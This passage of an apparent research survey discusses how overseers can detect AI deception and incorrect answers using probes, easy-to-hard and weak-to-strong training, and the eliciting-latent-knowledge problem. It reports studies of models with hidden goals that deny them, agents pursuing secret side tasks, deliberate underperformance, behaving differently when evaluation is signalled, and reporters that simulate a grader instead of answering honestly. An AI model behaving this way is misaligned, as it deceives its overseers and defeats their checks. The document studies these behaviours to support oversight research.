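Perhaps no single probe can detect every kind of deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with probes fitted on instruction pairs. The model receives the same factual statement after a prompt to be honest and after a prompt to deceive, and the probe is trained to distinguish the two cases. The study left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probe would have to rely on the instruction and not on whether the statement was true.

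Across 2,000 probes fitted on Gemma 2 9B with different prompts, facts, layers and tokens, the choice of prompt pair explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7 per cent and the choice of facts 2.5 per cent. An overseer who wants to improve such a probe will therefore probably gain more from changing the prompts than from collecting more facts.

The standard prompt pair gave an average AUROC of 0.689 across ten deception datasets. The best single replacement, chosen on a small labelled validation set, raised this to 0.721. Choosing the best of 16 targeted probes separately for each dataset gave 0.797. On questions that pressured the model to deny facts it knew, AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

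The 0.797 is an upper limit, because Natarajan and colleagues used each dataset's labels to pick its probe. To test whether an overseer could pick in advance, they generated test sets for 16 known types of deception, such as evasion and forgery. The probe designed for a type ranked in the top three of 16 probes for 8 of the types, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the standard probe for 12. So matching a probe to a threat helps, but an overseer has to know which threat she faces, and even then she would fairly often be wrong about which probe is best.

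Probes of this kind raise their own aliasing problem, since the label records what the prompt asked for. Jayabahu calculates how often this label agrees with whether the model actually lied, when the model writes its own replies and the two prompts appear equally often:

agreement = ½ [(1 − lying rate under the honest prompt) + lying rate under the deceptive prompt]

A model that never lies under the first prompt and lies 89 per cent of the time under the second gives an agreement of 0.945. Only the remaining 5.5 per cent of examples can show whether a probe detects lying or just the instruction to lie, and a perfectly obedient model leaves no such examples. But Jayabahu does not claim that aliasing caused the 0.374 or any other published failure.

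### More varied training data

The other response to narrow probes is to fit one probe on many kinds of lie at once. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studies a benchmark on which narrow probes do badly. In its hardest dataset, Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions that it can in fact answer. A standard probe had an AUROC of 0.12 on that dataset. When it was excluded, a probe fitted on all the other datasets together reached about 0.92 on lies from datasets it was not trained on. But detecting lies was again harder than ranking them above honest answers. At thresholds that flagged 1 per cent of each dataset's honest answers, none of the six detectors compared in the paper caught half of the lies on any model.

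Hollinsworth and colleagues took pooling much further with FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They define a knowing falsehood as a statement that the model believes to be false, and they train almost entirely on cases that can be labelled from the transcript alone. About three-quarters of the transcripts come from existing datasets, with a follow-up question added, such as "Did you answer accurately?". If the first reply was honest, "No" is a falsehood, so the label follows from how the researchers built the example. They estimate that 0.74 per cent of the labels are wrong, treating the judgement of another language model, Claude Fable 5, as correct. The labels don't depend on which model is being examined, so anyone can reuse them.

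The researchers tested the probes on AI agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, a hidden side task that the user had not asked for. After each step, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". In the SHADE-Arena environments, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best language model monitoring the agent's actions as text. In the BashArena environments, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The probes' advantage was larger at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. For the largest Qwen model, the share of steps flagged after the side task began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher with one probe than with the main text monitor. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving when the training data ran out at about 153,000 transcripts.

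This is a success because the probes had trained mostly on short, artificial conversations written by other models. The result still depended on some labels from the test environments. The researchers used the harmless steps in the test data to set the threshold for each probe and text monitor. In BashArena, they also used a more specific question because vaguer ones gave too many false positives.

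A harder test is whether such probes can detect lies that no reader could identify from the transcript. Cooney and colleagues had trained models to have hidden goals and to deny them. Across 31 ordinary models that they prompted to lie, detectors improved as the models became more capable. On the models with hidden goals, however, the detectors that relied on activations or output probabilities dropped to a balanced accuracy of 0.50 to 0.65. (This is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed, so 0.5 is guessing.)

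Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on seven of those models and one of their own. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two others. The comparison somewhat favours the new probes, because an AUROC does not depend on finding a good threshold, and because the researchers kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the model's written reasoning. A much simpler method that requires no fitting did about as well. The researchers asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities of the two replies, which gave a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

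One model secretly promoted a fictional cloud company to business customers but behaved normally with free users. The probe recognized the model's denials to business customers almost perfectly (0.997), but caught only 2 per cent of its denials to free users, at a 2 per cent false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that with free users the model was playing a role in which it had no such goal. For another model, which underperformed at mathematics, the probe's AUROC was 0.63, rising to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the behaviour. The researchers argue that the model may not have believed it had the goal until then, so its earlier denial may not have been a lie. Under either explanation, an auditor who questions a model in the wrong setting can miss what it does elsewhere.

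### What correctness probes measure

Even a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods would pass a wrong answer that the model represents as true. The overseer wants to know which of her 800 answers are correct, so a probe fitted directly on correctness seems closer to what she needs. But the correct answers are usually also the ones the model represents as true.

*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct. Four models, with up to 14 billion parameters, answered each question eight times. Lu kept the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, then asked the model whether each selected answer was correct. The useful cases are those where the model misjudges its answer. For example, it might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and judge that correct, or give the right answer and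 judge it incorrect. A direction that tracks correctness should score the rejected right answers higher than the endorsed wrong ones.

Lu first computed a direction from the difference between right answers that the model endorsed and wrong answers that it rejected, so correctness and endorsement coincided completely. Beyond the early layers, this direction mostly ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. A direction fitted on the correctness labels of all the answers did the same in all eight tests of transfer between mathematics and questions about films. Lu selected cases in which the model was confident in its judgement and its answers varied, so the results don't show how often a probe would go wrong in ordinary use. But an overseer would most want an independent check in these cases, and the probe mostly repeats the model's own judgement.

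A correctness probe might not detect anything particular to the model. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) fitted probes on a model's activations at the end of a question to predict whether the model would answer correctly. They then tried to predict the same model's success from a different model's activations. If a model's activations contain private information about its success, they should predict it better than the other model's activations do.

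Over the full test sets, Ashuach and colleagues found no reliable advantage for probes on a model's own activations over probes on another model's. Both models were right or both were wrong on about 80 per cent of the factual questions and about 75 per cent of the mathematics questions, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions are hard for models in general. The researchers therefore tested the same fitted probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on a model's own activations now had a small advantage, closing about 5 per cent of the gap between the best AUROC from another model's activations and a perfect score. In mathematics there was no advantage. Results for a larger model with 32 billion parameters were broadly similar.

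The factual advantage is consistent with models differing in which facts they can recall, but it is very small. For Gemma-2-9B on trivia questions, with the larger model among the competitors, the reported figures imply an AUROC of roughly 0.53 against 0.50, averaged over layers. Most of these probes' apparent accuracy came from information that another model could get from the question. An overseer could use such a probe to decide which answers to check first, but it would be better evidence of how hard a question is than of whether the answer is right.

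## From questions people can check to questions they cannot

The overseer's simplest option is to fit a tool on the 200 answers she has checked and use it unchanged on the other 800. Researchers call this easy-to-hard generalization. She trains on questions people can check and hopes the result also holds on questions they cannot. This approach suits any tool that needs labels only while someone is building it. She could fit a probe or fine-tune the model itself this way.

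Mallen and colleagues point out that such a tool has to keep working through two shifts. The questions get harder, and the model may stop giving the answers it represents as true. The overseer can check the model's answers to her 200 questions. Among the 800, a topic or turn of phrase may lead the model to repeat a common human mistake, and she has no labels to help her find where that happens. Either shift can occur without the other, since a model can also give an untruthful answer to an easy question.

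### Alice and Bob

In 2023 Mallen and colleagues built "quirky" models to test both shifts. They fine-tuned eight language models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which made 96 quirky models. The fine-tuning taught each model to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic error when "Bob" appeared. In Bob's version of addition, a sum is right only if its first digit is one too high, so the model accepts 23 + 45 = 78 and rejects 23 + 45 = 68. In Bob's version of geography, the largest city in a region is always its capital.

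Each set had its own measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum or how few people live in a city. The easiest quarter of the questions counted as easy and the hardest quarter as hard. The researchers fitted probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. They reported the results as a share of a gap:

share recovered = (probe's AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

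The ceiling, the AUROC of a probe fitted with correct labels in Alice's contexts, averaged 0.87 on hard questions. The floor, from a probe fitted with Bob's wrong labels in Bob's contexts, averaged 0.53.

The best probe was a logistic regression on the activations for contrast pairs, in which the same question is completed with two opposite answers. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, recovering 75 per cent of the gap. When the name changed but the difficulty did not, it recovered 89 per cent. These are good average results, but the share recovered varies widely, from 92 per cent on questions about the sentiment of reviews to 49 per cent on subtraction and 40 per cent on science questions. For capitals the share is meaningless, because the models barely learned Bob's error and the floor (0.89) is so close to the ceiling (0.93).

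On Alice's questions, the model's output is the same as the correct answer, which is another case of what Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. When the name changed to Bob, probes in the middle layers mostly matched the correct answer. Probes in later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead, so Mallen and colleagues prefer the earliest layer where a probe does well.

An overseer could run this whole procedure herself. Mallen and colleagues used only labels from the training contexts to fit the probes and choose the layer and orientation. They needed labels for Bob's hard questions only to measure how well the probes did.

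They also tried a tool that raises an alarm without supplying an answer. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the scores of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new question's scores fell from its centre. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of up to 0.95. The detector did worse on datasets where fine-tuning had hardly changed the model's behaviour, so it was probably responding to the change in behaviour. If it had responded only to the name "Bob", it would have done equally well on every dataset.

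Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the probing experiment on Mamba, which has a recurrent design instead of the attention heads that most language models use. Probes fitted on Alice's easy questions again exceeded an AUROC of 0.70 on Bob's hard ones, so the effect does not depend on one architecture.

Two features of the design made the task easier than an overseer's. The fine-tuning taught each model the correct answers in Alice's contexts, so the researchers had put some of the knowledge there themselves. They also taught Bob's errors by adjusting only a small set of added weights. When they retrained all the weights, the best probe's share fell from 76 to 69 per cent, averaged over all but the largest model. A developer who trains a model for months on flawed feedback changes it far more than this retraining did.

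### Wider gaps in difficulty

Later work mostly suggests that easy-to-hard generalization is narrower than it first appeared. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) varies difficulty while holding the required knowledge constant. All its factual statements concern which country a city is in. The simplest is "The city of Paris is in France." Harder ones negate a fact, join two facts, or require a count, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A second series contains equations with one, two or three operations. A model that knows where the cities are has every fact it needs for the counting statements, so missing knowledge cannot explain a failure on them.

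Across four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, the probes were reliable mainly where the model only had to recall facts. They failed when it had to compute and store intermediate results, and just a few extra steps badly degraded transfer.

The choice of layer also caused problems. In Llama-3.1-8B, a probe fitted on plain statements was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, however, its AUROC on negated statements was near 0, so it scored "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. An overseer who picked the earliest layer that does well on easy questions would stop at about layer 4. She would see an excellent score on her plain statements and no sign that the probe was detecting something closer to the form of the sentence than to its truth.

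Other studies of probes are consistent with these findings. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalize reasonably well with limited supervision. Poulis and colleagues describe its results as strong for simple logical transformations of a statement and weaker for broad question-answering tests. *No Answer Needed* (2025) studied probes that predict from the question alone whether a model will answer it correctly. Probes trained on factual questions also worked on other factual questions, though their advantage over rival methods was smaller on harder questions that combine several facts. On school mathematics problems, they stayed near chance no matter how many training examples the researchers added, so more easy labels would not have helped. Canavan and colleagues also found easy-to-hard probes unreliable in their stress tests.

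Fine-tuning the model is the other way to use easy labels, and the evidence there is more divided. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, recount the dispute. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues had found that training on easy data works almost as well on hard questions as training on hard data, while other groups reported that hard data works best, or that data of matching difficulty does. Kordi and colleagues suspected that part of the disagreement came from relying on human opinions of what is hard. They estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a method from educational testing:

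chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 12 per cent chance for one of difficulty 3. A computer finds the values of θ and β that best explain all the recorded results.

The researchers sorted each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Gains were largest in neighbouring bins and shrank with distance, sometimes until the model did worse than before fine-tuning. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, models trained on the easiest bin did well on nearby bins, but their performance fell quickly from about the middle of the difficulty range. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on any one bin barely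 improved performance on the others.

Small training sets may explain part of this. In five of the six benchmarks, each bin held about 75 to 525 questions, which is very few for retraining every weight in a model. But MMLU-Pro had about 1,200 questions per bin and showed the same decline.

The training method probably matters more. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several ways of training models on easy instances of a procedure, such as three-step planning problems, by testing the models on harder instances, such as five-step problems. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, improved performance on the harder instances, and a form of reinforcement learning did best. The two results are therefore compatible, and an overseer might do better to reward correct answers on her 200 questions than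 to train the model to copy them. But when the same procedure appeared in a different representation, transfer was almost zero or even negative. That matters because hard questions in practice often differ from easy ones in form as well as in difficulty.

Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or question length, mostly had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. The highest correlation was 0.56, between difficulty and answer length on one mathematics benchmark. So many of the 800 questions the overseer cannot check may be no harder for the model than the 200 she can. But she cannot use this method to find out, because estimating β requires knowing which of the models' answers were correct.

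### The human simulator

All these experiments measure how much transfer occurs. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) instead makes a theoretical argument that easy labels may fail to determine what a model learns, even when the labels are perfect and the model is highly capable.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. The system then chooses actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. The footage may look good because the diamond is safe, or because someone has stolen it and tampered with the camera. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering, even though the footage doesn't show it.

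The natural remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can label the scenes they understand and hope that the reporter generalizes to the rest. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator reports, in human terms, what the predictor represents. A human simulator reports what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

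In every scene that people understand, their conclusions would be correct. The two reporters therefore give the same answers on all the training data and get the same training loss. Their answers differ only when the camera deceives people, and those are the scenes people wanted a reporter for. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

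The overseer's labels have the same weakness. A tool fitted on her 200 labeled answers might learn to predict whether an answer is true, or whether she would judge it to be true. If one of the hard answers misreads a contract in a way she would not notice, a tool that predicts her judgment will mark that answer as true, adding nothing to her own opinion.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for better training data that would separate the two reporters, and found a possible failure in each proposal. A person could operate the vault, invent tricks that would fool an observer, and label the results from inside knowledge. But a reporter could match those labels by simulating a more thorough human who checks for every trick a person might think of. AI assistants could help people understand and label still more cases, but the predictor may have learned things that no such assisted investigation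 would find with similar resources. Both proposals leave the simulator in place and only give it a better-informed human to simulate. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then they could not use it to label anything.

Christiano and colleagues deliberately looked for the worst case, and rejected a training strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They wrote that it was not obvious which reporter training would find, and did not argue that it usually produces a human simulator. They were also optimistic about progress on the problem.

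### A weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI system that receives a weather report and answers questions about the weather. Developers can check answers about temperature, rainfall and wind speed against the report. But the report does not mention sunshine, so both the system and its developers have to infer whether the sun was shining.

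Some invented details show how training can go wrong. Suppose the person grading the answers judges sunshine from temperature and rainfall alone, and calls every warm, dry day sunny. This is always correct in the region that supplies the training data. The developers then use the system in a second region, where smoke gathers on warm, dry days without wind and hides the sun. Of the warm, dry days there, 70 per cent are windy, so "sunny" is still the best guess for someone who ignores the wind. The system has learned how smoke behaves and takes the wind into account.

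| Day | Sun shining? | Grader's judgement | Honest system | Simulator of the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region: warm, dry, windy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First region: warm, dry, calm | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| First region: cool, wet | No | No | No | No |
| Second region: warm, dry, windy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second region: warm, dry, calm | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Only the last row distinguishes the honest system from the simulator, and training includes no days like it. A million more days from the first region would not help tell the two apart. If the developers included days from the second region and had the same person grade them, the honest system would lose marks on the calm days for giving the right answer.

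### The theorem and its proof

Friedl and colleagues represent such a situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph of variables in which arrows show what affects what, with special nodes for the system's decisions and its reward.

- A variable is latent for someone if they do not observe it directly when they make a decision. In this problem, the variables that matter are those latent for the people asking the questions.
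- An agent is a rule that gives a way of behaving for every version of the environment, such as each region in the weather example. It is robustly capable on a set of versions if its behaviour earns the highest possible expected reward in every one of them.
- A training strategy consists of a reward that depends only on things the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent and the data into a trained one.
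- An answer is honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. It is truthful if it is correct.

Honesty and truthfulness can differ, as when a football referee makes a wrong call in good faith because a linesman was mistaken. But Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the two coincide for an agent that is capable enough and observes enough to settle the question. Rewarding correct answers therefore seems a reasonable way to train for honesty.

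The theorem concerns a grader who never makes a mistake in the training environments but would make one in some other. Suppose the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that for all the developers know, it could produce any agent that earns the highest reward in training. Then it may produce a simulator of the grader instead of an honest agent.

The proof is short:

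1. Define two goals. The first gives a point for the answer that is most probably true, given what the agent observes. The second gives a point for the answer that matches the grader's.
2. The grader is always right in training, so the same behaviour is best for both goals in every training environment.
3. In some other environment the grader is wrong. There, the true answer earns a point under the first goal and nothing under the second, while the grader's answer does the reverse.
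4. Consider an agent that pursues the second goal as well as possible everywhere. By step 2 it earns the highest reward in training, so it counts as robustly capable there. By step 3 it gives dishonest answers elsewhere.
5. The strategy could produce any agent that is robustly capable in training, so it could produce this one.

In the weather example, the environment in step 3 is the second region, and the agent in step 4 is the one that calls the smoky day sunny.

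A companion theorem covers graders who do make mistakes during training. If an agent can learn to predict those mistakes, then under some technical conditions every robustly capable agent must simulate the grader, because copying the mistakes earns more reward than answering honestly. Unpredictable mistakes do not have this effect.

### What the theorem excludes

The theorem shows that rewarding an agent's answers alone can't guarantee that the agent is honest, even if every reward is correct. Collecting more labels or labelling more carefully doesn't change this, as long as the grader could still be wrong somewhere outside the training data.

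Santos-Grueiro (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about testing a finished model in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If a model can detect signs that it is being evaluated, passing a finite set of behavioural tests shows only that it is one of the many possible models that would pass, some of which behave differently outside the tests. As a demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small Llama model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and less reliably when the same intent was only implied.

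Friedl and colleagues' proof depends almost entirely on the assumption of indifference. If training could produce any agent that does well on the data, it follows almost immediately that it could produce a bad one. The same reasoning would show that no finite set of examples can guarantee that a model has learned addition, yet models do learn to add. The theorem gives no probability for the bad outcome, so it is consistent with a strategy that produces honest agents 99.9 per cent of the time. The title therefore overstates the result. The paper's contribution beyond the 2021 argument is an exact list of assumptions, which shows where a solution would have to differ.

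Some of those assumptions oversimplify the problem. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent divide the world into the same variables, and that every question refers clearly to one of them. Christiano and colleagues had seen a mismatch between human concepts and the model's as a central difficulty.

### What the theorem leaves open

Developers could use information from inside the model. The theorem covers strategies that depend only on what an agent does, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback. But this is not enough if the overseer uses the same labels to interpret what she finds. A probe fitted on easy questions could track either "true" or "what the grader would say", and its labels distinguish the two no better than the agent's did. The internal evidence has to distinguish them in some other way.

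Training might also favour honest agents without any label requiring it. Learning algorithms find some solutions more readily than others, a tendency known as inductive bias, and developers can strengthen it by adding a penalty or bonus. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to give a bonus to reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. If the footage always looked reassuring, a human simulator would always give the same reassuring answer and lose the bonus.

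The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. It uses these to pick one of the situations that a human would consider possible given the footage, then answers as if that situation were real. Its answers vary with the internal state but reveal nothing about the diamond. When simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating the predictor's state, so is this strategy, and a preference for simple or fast reporters would not rule it out.

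*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to train one model under many levels of oversight, telling it each time how good the oversight is, and then ask it at deployment to answer as if for an "ideal" evaluator. This gives the model examples of how answers should change as graders improve, which ordinary training lacks. But because the ideal evaluator never grades anything, the model has to extrapolate from the graders it has seen, and their labels are also consistent with "ideal" meaning merely the best human grader.

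Mallen and colleagues recovered the answers from the quirky models' activations and left the untruthful outputs alone. They did not train the models to be honest, so the quirky models are not a counterexample to the theorem. Their results are still relevant to inductive bias. A probe could fit the labels on Alice's questions by following either the truth or the model's output, and across 96 models the probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth. This is encouraging if a high probability of success is enough.

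This result is much weaker evidence about human simulators. Bob's rule for addition gives wrong answers to easy sums as well as hard ones, so Alice's easy labels rule out a probe that applies Bob's rule to every question. A human simulator would answer every easy question correctly and go wrong only on hard ones, so easy labels would not rule it out. To test this case, researchers could give Bob the errors of a competent but limited marker who gets every easy question right. They would then also have to fit the probe on easy questions in Bob's contexts, because the overseer's 200 labels come from this kind of marker.

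## Weak, partial and indirect labels

The overseer could label some of the 800 hard answers as best she can and accept that some labels will be wrong. Researchers call such labels weak, a term that also covers labels that give only part of the answer and labels from a judge less able than the model. Weak labels might still be enough if the model already represents the right answers, because they would only have to show it which task to do.

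### Training on a weaker model's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human overseer. (Collin Burns had also led the 2022 work on label-free probes.) They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the student, on those weak labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, and treated its accuracy as the ceiling. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

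performance gap recovered = (student − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, the student 80 and the ceiling 90, the student has recovered (80 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.67, or two-thirds of the gap. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1. Calculating any of the three accuracies requires correct labels, and the ceiling model also needs them for training. The overseer could calculate the fraction recovered for easy questions, but on the 800 hard ones she couldn't tell whether her student was more accurate than she was.

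The students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery could exceed 40 per cent when the student and supervisor were close in size, but it was near zero with the smallest supervisors. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, recovery was usually only about 10 per cent. This low figure is probably the most relevant result, because predicting preferences is the closest task to what human overseers do for AI developers.

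Burns and colleagues got more from the weak labels by adding a training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised median recovery on the language questions from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent. But none of their methods worked in every setting.

### Which mistakes the student copies

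Suppose a labeller gets 20 per cent of the labels wrong. If the mistakes are random, about 80 per cent of the labels for each kind of question are right, so a student that gives the most common label for each kind is always right. Extra labels help the student learn to do this. But if the mistakes all fall on one kind of question, such as contracts with a double negative, the labels for that kind are consistently wrong. A student that learns this pattern scores 80 per cent, the same as the labeller, and extra labels only help it copy the mistakes.

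Burns and colleagues demonstrated the difference with linear probes on a set of science questions. In one version, the supervisor used some of the student's own activations, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's errors perfectly, and it was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. In another version, the researchers randomly flipped correct labels until they were only as accurate as the supervisor's, and the student was much more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

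Fine-tuned language models fell in between. They often agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was correct, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the size gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the recovery on language questions, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

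Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did, which is encouraging but may not hold for human supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour very well, whereas the students in their experiments may not have already had a representation of a smaller model's mistakes. Human mistakes could therefore be easier to copy, which would make the human simulator a more likely outcome than these experiments suggest.

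Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that the most accurate of several weak labellers can be the wrong choice for an overseer, at least for students that learn linearly. The best choice depends on which of a labeller's errors the student learns. They also prove that unlabelled data cannot determine which labeller to choose. One of their examples uses three independent coin tosses, u, v and z, each worth +1 or −1. The labeller gives the value 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z.

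| Truth | Labeller's average squared error | Student's average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| ½u + v | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| −½u − v | 11.25 | 8.25 |

The student is worse than its labeller in the first case and better in the second, but the inputs, labels and trained student are identical in both, so an overseer needs correct labels to tell which case applies. Li and Cai show that the number needed depends on how many comparisons between labellers remain open, not on the size of the student's representation. She might therefore need fairly few, but they would have to come from the questions at issue, and her 200 come from easier ones. She would have to choose which hard answers to pay an expert to check, a choice that also arises during reinforcement learning.

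*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* suggests that developers who know how their evaluators go wrong can tell the model. In a small test, a user gives an answer to a one-digit sum, and the model has to output whether it is correct. The researchers deliberately rewarded the model for agreeing with wrong answers, by an amount that varied between examples, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. When the prompt then described an evaluator who could not be swayed, false agreement averaged 21.6 per cent, compared with 47.9 per cent for a model trained without the descriptions. The method worked in six of the nine training runs. It also depends on an accurate description of the evaluator's weakness, so it can't correct a bias that nobody has noticed.

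### What the student already knows

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied how much a student's success depends on pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They trained 154 versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining, on weak labels from a supervisor model with about 1 billion parameters. The labels were for how helpful or harmless a reply is. The earliest students, including roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, failed to beat their supervisor. Later students did beat it, and their accuracy eventually levelled off, with some fluctuation.

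This fits the idea that weak labels draw out what a model already represents. Yao and colleagues also found that students did better when a linear probe could read the relevant concept more accurately from the pretrained model. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in student performance. This is less surprising given that they froze each pretrained model and trained only a linear layer on top, so the student was itself a kind of probe.

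In their mathematical model of the process, the bound on the student's final error includes a term for the supervisor's systematic bias, which more training does not remove. The model replaces pretraining with a simple statistical procedure, so it is at best a rough guide to real systems. Burns and colleagues also warn that knowledge may be artificially easy to elicit from today's students, because they were trained on a great deal of text in which people give correct answers. Knowledge that no human has written down could be harder to draw out with weak labels.

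### Deciding which weak labels to trust

Another approach is to throw away the weak labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, fit a small neural network that uses the weak model's activations at the last token of its answer to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. They call this network a trust function. They train the student on only the highest-scoring answers.

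A trust function is a correctness probe on the weak model, and fitting it requires correct labels. For general knowledge, the researchers fitted it on one labelled benchmark, MMLU, and applied it to five others. For mathematics, they fitted it on a set of competition problems, used it to filter answers to a harder set, and tested the student on a third. For chess, they fitted it on some puzzles and applied it to others from the same collection. The AUROC was 0.92 for general knowledge, 0.83 for the harder mathematics problems and 0.91 for chess.

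The table gives accuracy in per cent for the largest Qwen student in each area when trained by the smallest Qwen teacher. Every method had the same number of training examples.

| | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Mathematics | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
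| Chess | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

Training on trusted labels worked nearly as well as training on correct labels, or better. In the first two rows, though, training on random weak labels gave most of the improvement. These rows also show a weakness in the performance gap recovered as a measure. On general knowledge, the untrained student would score (79.4 − 52.6) / (87.0 − 52.6) = 0.78 before seeing any weak labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this by measuring from the untrained student's accuracy. On that scale, random weak labels recover 87 per cent of the gain from correct labels, and trusted labels recover 101 per cent.

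In chess, the choice of puzzles mattered more than the labels. The trust function favoured easier puzzles, much as a correctness probe can respond to how hard a question is. When the researchers kept its selection but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6 per cent. This was almost as high as with the teacher's moves, and well above the 39.9 per cent from correct labels on randomly selected puzzles. Easiness explained only part of the benefit, since randomly chosen puzzles of matching difficulty helped the smaller students but not the larger ones.

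An overseer with 200 labels could fit only a mediocre trust function. In a separate chess experiment, the AUROC was 0.76 with 100 labels, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. Trust functions also did worse when the task format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

She would have to decide how high a score is high enough, too. Uzunoğlu and colleagues propose a rule that limits the share of wrong labels among those she keeps, using a small labelled sample of the target questions. For a fixed threshold, the bound they use is

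upper limit = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of labelled examples above the threshold and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. To show with 95 per cent confidence that at most 10 per cent of the trusted labels are wrong, she would need 150 labelled examples above the threshold without one mistake among them. For her purposes, all 150 would have to be hard questions.

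### Comments instead of grades

It is often easier to spot a skipped step in an argument than to judge whether the conclusion is right. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weak model as this kind of critic. The weak model comments on a strong model's answer to a question, and the strong model then revises the answer. The comment need not contain a solution or a verdict.

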